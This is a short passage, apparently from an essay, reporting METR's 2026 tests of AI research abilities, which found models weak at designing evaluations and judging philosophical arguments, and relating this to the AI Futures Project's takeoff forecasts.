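Two weeks after the Anthropic report, METR published new tests of AI's research abilities in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The title describes the general trend, but the results were uneven. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical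 arguments. In the AI Futures Project's model, the fastest takeoffs depend on AI developing excellent judgement about what to try next, and AI was weakest at judgement in these tests.
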